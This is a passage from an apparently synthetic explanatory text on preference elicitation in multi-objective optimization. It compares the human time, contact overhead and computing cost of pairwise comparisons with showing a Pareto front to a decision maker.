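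Those times come from reading a list, and a plotted curve with two objectives should be quicker to judge. If comparing a pair still took 10.7 seconds, showing the front would be better only if our buyer could pick from the curve in less than about 17 seconds.

In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, the program could ask for a pairwise comparison, the best of ten, or a full ranking of ten, and chose whichever was expected to give the most information per second. It rarely asked for the best of ten. People spend most of their time reading the options, and each further place they rank adds only about 1.4 seconds. So if we show a front, it may be worth asking for the person's second and third choices too.

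The time it takes to reach the person can change which method is better. Suppose that contacting a busy engineer and reminding them of the problem takes five minutes per question. Asking about a pair then takes 311 seconds and showing the front takes 334, so the front only needs to be 7% more valuable to be the better choice. This applies when long tests separate the questions. If the engineer is available for a whole session, the maker spends the five minutes only once and can then ask about many pairs.

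Computing matters only if the person has to wait for it or if it uses up the testing budget. Choosing which front to show takes many more calculations than choosing a pair, but still little time with two objectives. If the engineer had to wait 30 seconds before each front, the front would take about six times as long as a pair. Running real tests just to draw the front is worse. Even if an hour of computing counts for only a hundredth of an hour of the person's time, one extra 20-hour test makes the front take about 70 times as much effort as a pair. In the laptop example, a pick from the front never gave more than 3.2 times as much information as the best pair, so no front query could justify the extra test. It makes more sense to draw the front from what the surrogates already predict, and to run the next test only if it helps the search.
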